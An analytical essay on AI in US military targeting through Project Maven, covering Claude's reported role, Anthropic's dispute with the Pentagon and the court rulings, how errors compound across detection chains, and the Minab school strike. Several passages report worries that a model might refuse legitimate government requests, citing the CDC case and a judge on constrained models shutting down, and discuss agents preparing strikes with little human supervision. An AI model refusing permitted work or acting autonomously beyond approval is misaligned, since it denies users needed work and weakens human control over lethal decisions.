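The first language model in Maven was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks. From March 2025 the Department of Defense used Claude Gov, a set of versions for national security work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). An agreement worth up to $200 million followed in July. At first, no other leading AI company had models on the classified networks, so Maven depended on one supplier. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor".

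The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command used Claude in the attack on Iran for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" (quoted in Olson, 2026, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*). "Target identification" could mean almost anything from summarizing reports on a known headquarters to proposing a new target.

Some accounts claim a much larger role for language models. Klare writes, without naming a source, that commanders can use Maven with Claude to generate lists of targets by type, rank them by strategic importance, and produce new lists from damage reports within minutes. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That claim is weak because US forces struck about that many targets that day, and staff had planned many of those strikes long before. Military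 experts told Semafor in March that AI mainly helped with unknown or moving targets, not with fixed ones the military had already identified.

Others deny that Claude had such a role. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News that the military was using Claude extensively in Iran but that it did not draw up target lists. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has said that AI isn't picking the targets. Both have an obvious interest in saying so. Defense One, which has less at stake, calls Claude an add-on that helps the other modules work together and doesn't recommend targets directly. It notes that Maven's data fusion and damage assessment are older than language models, and that Palantir's platform offered other models before Claude arrived. This is good evidence that Maven can run without Claude, but it doesn't show what staff did with Claude while they had it.

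The two sides may partly be describing the same use. If an officer asks Claude for the ten most important radar stations in a database that analysts built years ago, Claude adds no new targets, but it ranks the existing ones and leaves out all but ten. The most plausible reading of the reports is that Claude searched, summarized and sometimes sorted material that people and other software had produced. How much the sorting affected which targets US forces struck, and in what order, is unknown.

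The evidence that Claude drafted legal justifications for strikes is even weaker. Neither the Journal's list of uses nor the tools in Palantir's documentation include legal work on strikes. The closest documented function is the library of disclosure rules, which covers sharing intelligence. A general model could certainly draft a legal justification if a lawyer asked it to, and a military lawyer in a hurry might ask, but it would be a guess to say that any did.

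### The dispute over "any lawful use"

Anthropic's contracts allowed many military uses, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. In the fall of 2025, the department asked the company to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

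Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was a danger to the military, even though the second implied that the military needed it. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the department six months to phase them out. The attack on Iran began on February 28. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic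 a supply-chain risk on March 3.

The department mainly argues that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Michael said Anthropic had offered to allow exceptions to its two restrictions if the department called for permission in real time, which would be unworkable in combat. In his memo on the designation, he also warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, similarly stresses the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over its lawful uses.

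Amodei replied that the department makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He argued that current models can't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that lawmakers hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. The company also couldn't enforce its restrictions by technical means. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic can't see the military's prompts, and can't alter or shut down a model once the department has it.

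This is a good answer to the fear of sabotage in the middle of an operation, but a weaker one to the worry that a model might refuse a legitimate request because of how its maker trained it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had this problem in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude declined some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it, but a targeting cell might not have time to wait for a fix.

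Neither restriction covered most of what Maven does. On the ordinary reading, staff who use a language model to search for targets, summarize the intelligence and draft the plan are not waging autonomous warfare as long as a person approves each strike. Anthropic's limit therefore depended on the human approval being a real decision, which the company had no means of checking.

### Two rulings and new suppliers

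Hegseth had used two laws to make the designation, and the courts have reached opposite results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco set aside the designation under one of them and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She also found it hard to reconcile the label with an email Michael sent Amodei the day after the designation, saying they were "very close" on a contract. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

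On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the law as a 2018 act on federal purchasing security and quotes the majority's view that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its systems. Even a complete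 victory for Anthropic wouldn't put Claude back into Maven, because Lin accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers.

The department has signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, to use their models on classified networks. On October 11, Sankar told CBS that the military had already replaced Claude, with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). He said the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which anyone can download and run. People who build applications on the platform choose among them. Sankar didn't say which model handles which of Maven's functions.

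Palantir sells the ability to switch models, so its executive has a reason to describe the switch as painless. Michael had said earlier in the year that he couldn't easily turn on other models, because connecting software to classified systems takes a lot of work. Perhaps engineers did that work over the summer. But "no effect on operations" could mean only that the tools kept running. A new model may answer every question but omit different information than Claude did. Staff who had learned where Claude tended to go wrong would have to learn what errors the new models tend to make. With several models to choose from, two analysts may also get different answers from the same records. Comparing the answers would be useful, but the differences could cause confusion if nobody does.

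### Omissions, inventions and borrowed evidence

Suppose a patrol reports that the truck beside the wood is carrying long tubes, which might be for rockets or irrigation, and that the light was too poor to tell. A language model condenses forty such reports for the morning briefing and writes "possible rocket launcher beside the wood". The phrase is defensible, but it omits the possibility that the tubes were irrigation pipes. The original report still exists, but few people will open it, because the summary was meant to save them from reading it.

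A model may also add something that no source contains, such as the name of a unit or the time of a sighting, because reports of this kind usually include one. These additions are hard to notice when they are plausible. Wording can also mislead even when the facts are right. For example, a classifier may label an object a launcher with a score of 0.6, and the model may then write that the object is "assessed to be a launcher". In intelligence writing, "assessed" suggests that an analyst weighed the evidence. The phrase also doesn't show whether the label rests on a single score of 0.6 or was confirmed by three sensors.

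The summary can then be mistaken for separate evidence. If someone saves it to the truck's record, the next model to search that record finds two documents that mention a launcher and may write that two sources agree, although only the patrol saw the truck. People make this mistake too, but a platform that feeds one model's output into another can make it in seconds. Palantir's examples include an agent that reads detections from drone sensors and recommends next steps.

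Public tests provide little evidence of how often any of this happens in targeting. Before each new version of Claude went into use, the department and its cloud providers tested it with prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its answers with people's, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. That is the right sort of test, but the court's order gives no error rates. The Air Force's 2025 experiments are a rough parallel, although some of the software may not have been based on language models. The plan to use an infrared-guided weapon under cloud would have seemed sound to anyone who didn't know how the weapon works. But the best tool worked from documents that its makers had tidied up, which nobody does for reports from a real war. The missile-defense simulation gave its language model complete data, so it couldn't show how a model handles a witness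 who isn't sure what he saw.

Human staff officers leave things out too, and a tired one may do so more often than a good model. A language model also makes it easy to look for evidence for the opposite conclusion. An officer can ask for every piece of evidence that a truck is civilian and get an answer faster than by searching the files. This may be the most useful thing the technology could do for judgment in a targeting cell, but it only helps if the officer thinks to ask and has time to read the reply.

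Sankar's own figures raise doubts about whether there is time to check each target. He told CBS that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. That is about 14 seconds per strike, enough to read a two-line summary but not to open the patrol report behind it. He may have meant only the scheduling of targets that others had already checked, in which case his comparison leaves out the time spent checking.

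### Is Maven still a set of narrow components?

Before language models, Maven could be described as a collection of programs that each did one task, and arguably it still can be. The weapon-ranking program does the same arithmetic whether an officer opens it with a mouse or a language model calls it, and a model that only searches documents can't move a card across the target board. Defense One compares Claude to a sophisticated interface, which is fair for these uses.

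But a general model can be involved in many steps. It might summarize the reports on a truck, rank the truck near the top of a list, and draft the request to strike it. When separate narrow programs do this work, one program can pass bad data to the next, but the next is not especially likely to make the same mistake itself. If the same model does all three steps, a tendency to read ambiguous tubes as rockets could affect each of them. The officer would see a summary, a ranking and a request that agree, and might mistake that agreement for independent confirmation.

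The larger change comes with agents, which are models that choose their own steps and call tools repeatedly to pursue a task, without a new instruction each time. Claude could work this way if given tools, and both sides in the San Francisco case accepted that the risk of mistaken judgments rises when a model does so with little supervision. Maven Agent Studio gives assistants tools, though the published description doesn't specify how much they may do unasked. Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy goes further with Agent Network, a project to develop agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out the kill chain.

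In Cameron Stanley's demonstration, a person put the car on the target board with three clicks. An agent with the right permissions could watch for new detections, open the records, add the car to the board, run the weapon-ranking program and write the request for approval. Each component would still do its narrow task, but the agent would decide which one to run next and what input to give it. Three clicks are a weak check, but they required somebody to have the car on the screen, and that person could have noticed the family with the shopping.

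Whether such a system is still a set of narrow components therefore depends mostly on what its general model is allowed to do without human approval. Two headquarters could run the same model on the same platform, one as a search tool and the other as an agent that prepares strikes from start to finish. No public source shows that agents in Maven nominate targets on their own, and Defense One reports that department policy still requires people to select every target. An agent that filled the board with proposed targets and left an officer to confirm each one would arguably comply, since the officer would still formally make the selection.

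## How do mistakes pass from one model to the next?

A detector can miss a real target or mark something that isn't one. Its recall is the share of real targets it marks, and its false-alarm rate is the share of everything else it marks by mistake. An analyst deciding how far to trust a mark needs to know the detector's precision, the share of its marks that are right. Recall and the false-alarm rate aren't enough to work out precision, which also depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common real targets are among the objects in view.

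### A chain with three checks

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a drone films 10,000 objects, of which 100 are rocket launchers. A detector with a recall of 70 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent marks 70 launchers and 99 other objects. A classifier then keeps 90 percent of those launchers and 20 percent of the 99 other objects. An analyst reviews what is left. For simplicity, assume the analyst never rejects a real launcher.

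| Stage | Launchers | False entries | Share that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All objects | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| After the detector | 70 | 99 | 41% |
| After the classifier | 63 | about 20 | 76% |
| After an analyst who catches half of the false entries | 63 | about 10 | 86% |
| After an analyst who catches a tenth of them | 63 | about 18 | 78% |

Most of the detector's marks are wrong, even with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, because that rate applies to 9,900 objects. A company could truthfully advertise it as 98.7 percent accurate, because it classifies 9,871 of the 10,000 objects correctly, but a detector that never marked anything would be 99 percent accurate.

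With r for recall, f for the false-alarm rate and b for the base rate, the formula is

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

If the same software and the more careful analyst are moved to a town where only 10 of the 10,000 objects are launchers, the detector marks seven launchers and 100 other things, and the final list contains about six launchers and ten false entries. Most of the list is now wrong, even though the error rates of the models and the analyst haven't changed. A precision figure from a stretch of front where nearly every vehicle is military is therefore a poor guide to how the same models will do in a city.

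The chain in the table also loses 37 launchers, and the analyst can't recover them because they never reach the screen. Developers can raise recall by accepting marks with lower scores, but this lets in more false alarms. A missed launcher may kill people, so the setting with the fewest false alarms isn't necessarily the best one.

### Errors that the checks share

The two analysts in the table may be equally skilled. Suppose that 79 of the detector's 99 false marks are rocks, sheds and shadows, and the other 20 are trucks carrying long pipes. The classifier discards the 79 and keeps all the trucks. The analyst sees only these trucks, each labeled "launcher", in the same blurred images that misled both models. It wouldn't be surprising if the analyst caught only two of the 20 mistakes.

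If someone had tested this analyst beforehand on all 99 false marks, the analyst would have scored well, catching the 79 easy ones and two of the trucks, or 82 percent. Multiplying the classifier's and analyst's miss rates gives about four false entries getting through (99 × 0.2 × 0.18), but 18 do. This calculation works only if the analyst is as likely to catch the marks that fooled the classifier as any others, and here the easy marks that produced the good test score never reach the analyst.

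Shared errors have the opposite effect on real targets. If three stages each keep 90 percent of the launchers, multiplying the rates gives 73 percent kept by all three. But if all three stages miss the same well-hidden tenth, 90 percent get through. So when errors overlap, multiplying accuracies understates how many real targets a chain keeps and overstates how many false ones it removes.

A second analyst looking at the same picture adds less protection than a check that fails on different objects than the analysts do. Andreasen writes in his Modern War Institute article that an electronic warfare team may recognize the source of a signal when a video analyst can't. Pipes under a tarpaulin may look like launch tubes, but they don't transmit. This check still fails if staff attach a real launcher's signal to the wrong truck.

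### How doubt disappears

Software can hide how uncertain a classification is by replacing the classifier's score with a label. If it shows every object that scores above 0.5, trucks that score 0.55 and 0.98 may both appear as "launcher". If the scores are reliable, about 45 of every 100 objects that score 0.55 will be something else, compared with two of every 100 at 0.98. The next program can't treat them differently if it receives only the label. A weapon-assignment program that gives each launcher a value of 10 will also treat them the same, unless someone has programmed it to discount uncertain ones.

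Passing the score along would help, but only if the score is reliable. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental target-recognition program that did well in perfect conditions. After a subtle change, it was right about 25 percent of the time, although its scores implied 90 percent. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong", according to Air Force Times. The test dates from 2021 and doesn't measure current models' error rates, but it shows why a high score is weak evidence in conditions the developers haven't tested.

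Maven's first models, in Somalia, assessed each frame of video separately, so the mark on an object flickered when they recognized it in some frames and not in others. Manson told Hendrix that operators found this very distracting. A steady mark is easier to work with, but the flicker accidentally warned operators that the identification was uncertain. The team also had to decide whether to mark a person with a box or a blob, since a blob could hide a weapon or a harmless object on the person's shoulder.

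A hundred frames with a box around the same truck shouldn't count as a hundred independent sightings, because whatever misled the model in one frame is probably still there in the next. The same mistake can occur with written reports. Suppose the odds that a truck is a launcher are one to four, and that a report of a launcher is four times as likely if the truck is one than if it isn't. After one report the odds are even. Three independent reports would raise them to 16 to one, or 94 percent. But if all three come from people who looked at the same photograph, the odds are still about even, and an officer who counts the reports separately will be nearly certain without good reason. Several crews and programs adding to one map can easily create duplicates. Andreasen wants units to train with duplicates, conflicting labels and out-of-date tracks.

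An old record is harder to spot because it may have been right when someone wrote it. A building's use can change while its entry stays the same, as happened before the strike on the school in Minab. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying the building as a school. A later program can check that coordinates have the right number of digits and that a category is on the list, but an outdated entry passes both tests.

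Ranking then moves some of the worst mistakes to the top. Suppose an area contains 1,000 ordinary trucks and ten launchers. A classifier labels 980 of the trucks and nine of the launchers correctly, but labels the other 20 trucks as launchers. If commanders have put launchers first, 20 of the top 29 entries on the list are trucks, even though the classifier labeled about 98 percent of the vehicles correctly. The launcher that it labeled a truck goes to the bottom. Staff will probably also handle the top 29 entries fastest and give them the best weapons.

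A chain can go wrong even when the detector is right. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a strike near the Syrian village of Barisha during the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. One of the men in the vehicle, Barakat, told NPR that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. The friends were killed and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

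There was a vehicle, so an accuracy test would count the detection as correct. If Barakat's account is right, the mistake came afterwards, when someone judged a vehicle near a raid to be a threat. The public account doesn't show what else the commander knew. But a detector with better recall shows people more objects, including civilian vehicles they would otherwise have missed.

### What the detectors have scored

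Most public figures for Maven describe models that developers have since retrained or replaced, and are mainly useful as history. According to Kraus, more than half of the early detections in Somalia were wrong. *Point, click, destroy* reports that some models labeled clouds as flying school buses, and that in Afghanistan in 2018 they mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. Their success rate there rose to about 70 percent but fell to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle rather than dusty yellow ground.

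The same thing happened in Ukraine in 2022. Manson told The Wire China that the models failed to recognize objects in snow, and that detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent. They also couldn't distinguish intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off, so they were no use for assessing damage. A crew relying on such a model could return to attack a wreck. The team collected satellite images of the Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv and had the suppliers retrain the models, and the scores then began to recover.

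That took time, and an army may have little of it at the start of a war in unfamiliar terrain. Retraining didn't remove the false alarms either. Long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometer it assessed, according to *Point, click, destroy*. The review doesn't give the number of correct detections, so the share of its detections that were correct is unknown.

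More recent tests are public, but they don't involve Maven or Delta. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of freely available detectors on military footage from France and Norway, part of it in snow. The footage isn't public, so no model could have trained on it. All military and civilian vehicles counted as a single class, which made the task fairly easy in one respect, but the best model's average precision only approached 30 percent.

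Average precision combines precision and recall across many score thresholds, so this doesn't mean that 70 percent of the marks were wrong. The test also can't isolate the effect of snow, because the researchers filmed from the air in France and from the ground in Norway. All the models struggled with small objects seen from the air. Training on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities improved the results from the air but made them worse from the ground. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that developers still need images from the setting where they will use a model, much as the Maven team had found in Ukraine.

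The imagery agency NGA says in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that Maven's detection models can tell objects from non-objects "with high accuracy". It has also introduced formal evaluation criteria and a standard "model card" (a summary of a model's properties), and has accredited two models, one of them from Maven, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. So the agency presumably has error rates, at least for the accredited Maven model, but no current recall or false-alarm rate for Maven seems to be public for any terrain or class of object. Manson said the models for recognizing Chinese ships, a priority since 2023, had many problems and their accuracy was "not where anyone would want it to be".

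Even if the ministry's 70 percent figure for Delta refers to recall, it doesn't show how many of the marks sent to reviewers are false. The detector in the table would give them ten false marks for every 70 launchers if its false-alarm rate were 0.1 percent, and 495 if the rate were 5 percent.

There are no public figures for the later checks by Maven's analysts and Delta's reviewers either. The most useful figure would be the share of the models' mistakes that people catch in ordinary use, because it would show which of the two analysts in the table is more realistic. An average from a training course wouldn't show this if the course used mistakes that were easy to catch.

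### Camouflage and decoys

Errors come from opponents' deliberate deception as well as from conditions such as snow. Camouflage makes models miss real targets or mislabel them, and decoys make them detect false ones. An opponent can reuse any method that works, so an average error rate from peacetime tests may be far too low.

Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) measured part of this problem in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*. They trained a detector on 15 classes of military vehicle without camouflage. Its performance fell substantially on real photographs of vehicles under branches, nets and a covering that conceals them from several kinds of sensor. Most of the photographs were close-ups in which the vehicle was still clearly visible, so the main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart. The test included the Russian T-90 tank and the German Leopard 2,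 which Ukraine uses, so the detector could mistake a friendly tank for an enemy one.

The researchers then used image-generating models to add artificial camouflage to the training pictures. This raised the detector's score by 20.1 points out of 100 for branches and 14.4 for nets, but only 4.4 for the special covering, which was rare in the image generators' training data. The detector had just 24 real training pictures per class, whereas a single Maven model might need 10,000, so gains of this size may not carry over to Maven. The result is encouraging for known types of camouflage, but an opponent can still invent a type that nobody has added to the training pictures.

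A good decoy also creates the kind of shared error that makes a chain hard to correct. Its maker designs it to look like a launcher on camera, and it may fool the detector, the classifier and the analyst for the same reason. Adding a second video of it to the record only makes the mistake look better supported. A different type of sensor may expose the decoy, unless its maker designed it to fool that sensor too.

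### Are people any better?

People who work without AI also make terrible mistakes. In Afghanistan in 2001, US troops were calling in a strike when their device's battery ran out. When the device came back on, it had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own, and the missile hit the Americans. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul, carried out without Maven, killed ten civilians. Kraus reports that a member of the Maven team later wrote that the civilians would have lived if the military had put AI on drone feeds sooner. Another team member, who had witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011, told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human."

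That last claim is not true in general. In tests summarized in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, while human analysts from the 18th Airborne Corps managed 84 percent. The figures date from 2024, and current models may well do better. They also understate what Maven could add at the time, because a person can look at far fewer images. If analysts have time for only 1,000 of the 10,000 objects in the earlier example, they will see about ten launchers and recognize eight of them, whereas the chain with the software finds 63.

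A weaker model can also help a better analyst if the two make different mistakes. If we read the analyst's 84 percent and the model's 60 percent as recall on the same images, and their misses are unrelated, together they will find about 94 percent of the targets. If the model misses everything the analyst misses, the total stays at 84 percent. Their average scores don't show how much their misses overlap.

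Maven also did better than analysts in individual cases. Just before one drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. This is good evidence that a detector can protect civilians by finding them sooner. But the team chose the video because a person had nearly missed something in it, and the account doesn't give the number of false marks Maven made on it. A fair test would also include videos in which the analyst did well.

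Maven's team found it hard to compare the models with people, even with access to classified data. Manson told The Wire China that the team had no baseline for people and didn't think the two were doing the same job, since the models were supposed to search huge areas and leave the checking to analysts. This is a reasonable objection to testing a model alone against a person alone. A better test would compare a team that has the software with one that doesn't, using the same sensor feeds and deadlines and a realistic share of civilian objects. The organizers would need to count missed targets and false ones separately, and to establish what each object was without relying on either team's records.

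They should also count mistakes in total, not only as a percentage. If software halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong thing, but staff carry out five times as many strikes, two and a half times as many will go wrong. Real operations could in principle provide this comparison, but Shabibi reports that the number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven's models assisted is still classified. Researchers therefore can't separate the strikes that used the software from those that didn't.

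## What went wrong in the strike on the school at Minab?

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while children were in class. If the reported death toll is right, the strike was the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991, according to a senators' letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). The error seems to have begun with an old entry in a target database, and people had several chances to correct it.

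### The building and the missiles

The school shared a block with a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once belonged to the base. Between 2013 and 2016 the Iranians separated the two. They put up a fence, took down the watchtowers, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink, according to *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the strike. The school also had an online presence for years.

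The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies US commands with information on potential targets, still classified the building as part of the base. Officers at CENTCOM used this outdated data to create the strike coordinates, according to a March New York Times report quoted by Common Dreams.

The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. ProPublica reports that Bellingcat, which investigates using public sources, authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school, and that Iranian state media later showed Tomahawk fragments. No other country in the war is known to have Tomahawks. The number that hit the school is less clear. Just Security counts three strikes on the compound and Bloomberg counts two, and in July The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) listed the number as an open question. In the three-strike account, the principal moved the children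 to an inner prayer room after the first strike and phoned their parents to collect them, but the second strike hit that room.

The missiles probably landed where officers had aimed them, so more accurate missiles would have made no difference. Sources told The Washington Post (2026) that the school was on the target list and that officials may have mistaken it for an arms depot.

Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 182. Iranian state media reported the highest, 168 children and 14 adults. Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people were killed, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). Human Rights Watch staff matched some names on lists of the dead with details on body bags and caskets. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reports that the prosecutor in Minab later settled on 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26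 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. This is the most detailed count, and an Iranian official had little reason to publish a lower number than state media had. Most early reports described a girls' school, but the prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the pupils.

### The chances to stop the strike

The change in the building was visible without secret intelligence. A commercial satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Erfan summarizes in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). Erfan's newsletter is openly hostile to the Trump administration, but Bloomberg's findings came from officials involved in the military's unreleased review.

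In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database. This was probably the best chance to prevent the strike, because the analyst had looked at this particular building and judged that its use had changed. But a targeteer who opened the building's entry in the main database would have found only the old classification. Delta, by contrast, has a way to get corrections to the people who need them. The public accounts don't show whether Maven could search the system that held the analyst's note.

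Staff may have kept confirming the wrong entry after that. According to a letter to Hegseth published by Senator Kaine's office, the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" despite the analyst's concerns. The letter gives no details of who did this or how. Reviewers would have seen the soccer pitch in a recent photograph, but they would have found no discrepancy if they only compared the entry with other documents based on it.

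Senior commanders had another chance to catch the problem shortly before the war, but they bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date, three sources told CNN. The warnings were prompts in the military's target-development platform for staff to verify the intelligence again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Two of the sources said commanders went ahead for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war, according to Cohen's later CNN article, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

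These alerts were less useful than the analyst's note. They concerned the age of the intelligence, and nobody has reported that any of them mentioned a school. If hundreds of entries carried the same warning, it would also have done little to help commanders decide which to check first. Still, an old entry on a fixed building is fairly easy to check, since someone can look at a new picture. If CNN's sources are right, commanders did exercise judgment about the schedule, but they may have decided about a whole list of targets without considering this building at all.

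US doctrine also made CENTCOM's own staff responsible for catching the error. Just Security points out that targeting officers must use current data and review intelligence from all sources, and may not simply accept a database's existing classification. A military lawyer also checks that each target is lawful. But a lawyer who reads "naval facility" in the file has no reason to object, and staff who estimate civilian harm will expect few civilians inside. The choice of a Tomahawk may also have been sensible for the building described in the entry. If each review relied on the same wrong fact, they would all have failed together.

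If three missiles did hit the compound, there may have been one last chance to reassess the target between the first and the second. Just Security asks whether anyone did so or whether staff had programmed all the missiles in advance. No public account answers this.

### Old data, haste or software?

Outsiders can check the fence, the painted walls and the missile fragments. Nearly everything about what happened inside the military comes from officials who wouldn't give their names. The Washington Post spoke to more than a dozen anonymous sources, and CNN's account of the bypassed warnings relies on three. Some sources may have talked to several news organizations, so the number of articles that agree is a poor guide to the number of independent witnesses. Sources may also want to protect their own offices. A DIA official would probably rather talk about commanders who ignored warnings, and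 a CENTCOM official about bad data or disappointing software.

The simplest explanation, and the one with the best evidence, is that old data and human decisions caused the strike. Air Force Times reports that former military officials told Semafor that "Humans — not AI — are to blame", because people had maintained the stale data that went into Maven. The wrong classification dates from when the building was part of the base, which ended before Project Maven began in 2017. People failed to connect the analyst's note to the database and reportedly chose to ignore the alerts. The same kind of error happened without modern AI in 1999, when the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because it had relied on an outdated map.

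Nobody checked the old entry before the strike, and Bloomberg's sources blame haste. According to Erfan's summary, an order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February, and staff had much less time to finalize targets than in earlier wars. Building and vetting a target list, which had once taken hours, now took minutes. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site, after deep cuts to the staff who did that work.

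The school had stood apart from the base for about a decade, and by General Caine's account the attack followed months or years of planning, so haste in February can't explain why nobody corrected the entry in 2020 or 2024. It can explain why the last check failed, particularly if the late order sent staff back to the database for more targets than they had properly studied. CNN's sources suggest something like this when they describe a rush to provide targets. Commanders could have left doubtful buildings off the first day's list.

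In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) cites former officials who say that the military's AI systems largely worked as programmed, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. This is plausible for the campaign as a whole, but it isn't evidence about who looked at the Minab entry or for how long.

The strongest version of the claim that AI was to blame is that software picked out the school as a target. The Decoder's report that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day is weak evidence for this, and the building was in the database long before language models. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part. According to Just Security, officials have also said that an AI-assisted targeting system was unlikely to be the source of the error.

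A more modest claim is that Maven made the old error look more credible. Just Security suggests that if Maven took in the DIA's classifications without checking them, it may have "laundered" the error into the strike package "with a false aura of analytical confidence". This is plausible because old entries and fresh detections can look alike on Maven's map. But it is still a hypothesis about Minab, and nobody has published the screen or the target card that CENTCOM's staff saw.

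The best-supported account concerns what people expected of Maven. Officials told Bloomberg that some CENTCOM staff thought it would flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and it didn't do so for the school. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are accurate, some users relied on a check that Palantir didn't consider part of the product. After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the underlying intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target and for errors that human reviewers missed. The addition suggests that software could have helped to catch this error, and that it was dangerous to believe wrongly that Maven was already checking for such errors, though it doesn't prove that Maven malfunctioned in February.

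This account is hard to reconcile with CNN's. CNN's sources say the system contained warnings that commanders bypassed, while Bloomberg's say staff waited for a warning that never came. Both can be true if the alerts appeared in one program and those staff worked in another, or if senior officers dismissed the alerts before others saw the entries. Judging by the published summaries, neither report establishes whether the target-development platform with the alerts was part of Maven.

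The school would not have been hit without the old data, and the most likely reasons the data went uncorrected are haste and misplaced trust in the software. Blaming "humans, not AI" is misleading, because relying on a program for a check it doesn't perform is a human mistake that people can make only when they have the program.

Minab is also a poor test of AI targeting in general. The reported error was in a database entry, not in a detector's mark, so the case is weak evidence about computer vision. Finding out whether Maven made wrong strikes more or less common would require comparing strikes prepared with and without the software. Outsiders heard about this mistake because so many children died. They might never have heard about a missile that hit an empty warehouse because of an equally outdated entry. The AI Incident Database's *Palantir* page lists the strike among incidents involving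 AI, under a title that begins with "Purportedly", and that caution is reasonable. The case does show that a target can pass through a process that requires lawyers, targeteers and commanders to review it, even when a look at a public photograph would have ruled it out.

### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. The United States hasn't joined that treaty, but Just Security treats the rule as customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty. Article 52 defines a military objective by the circumstances "ruling at the time", so a classification that was correct in 2012 can't justify a strike in 2026. The article also requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a building such as a school is civilian.

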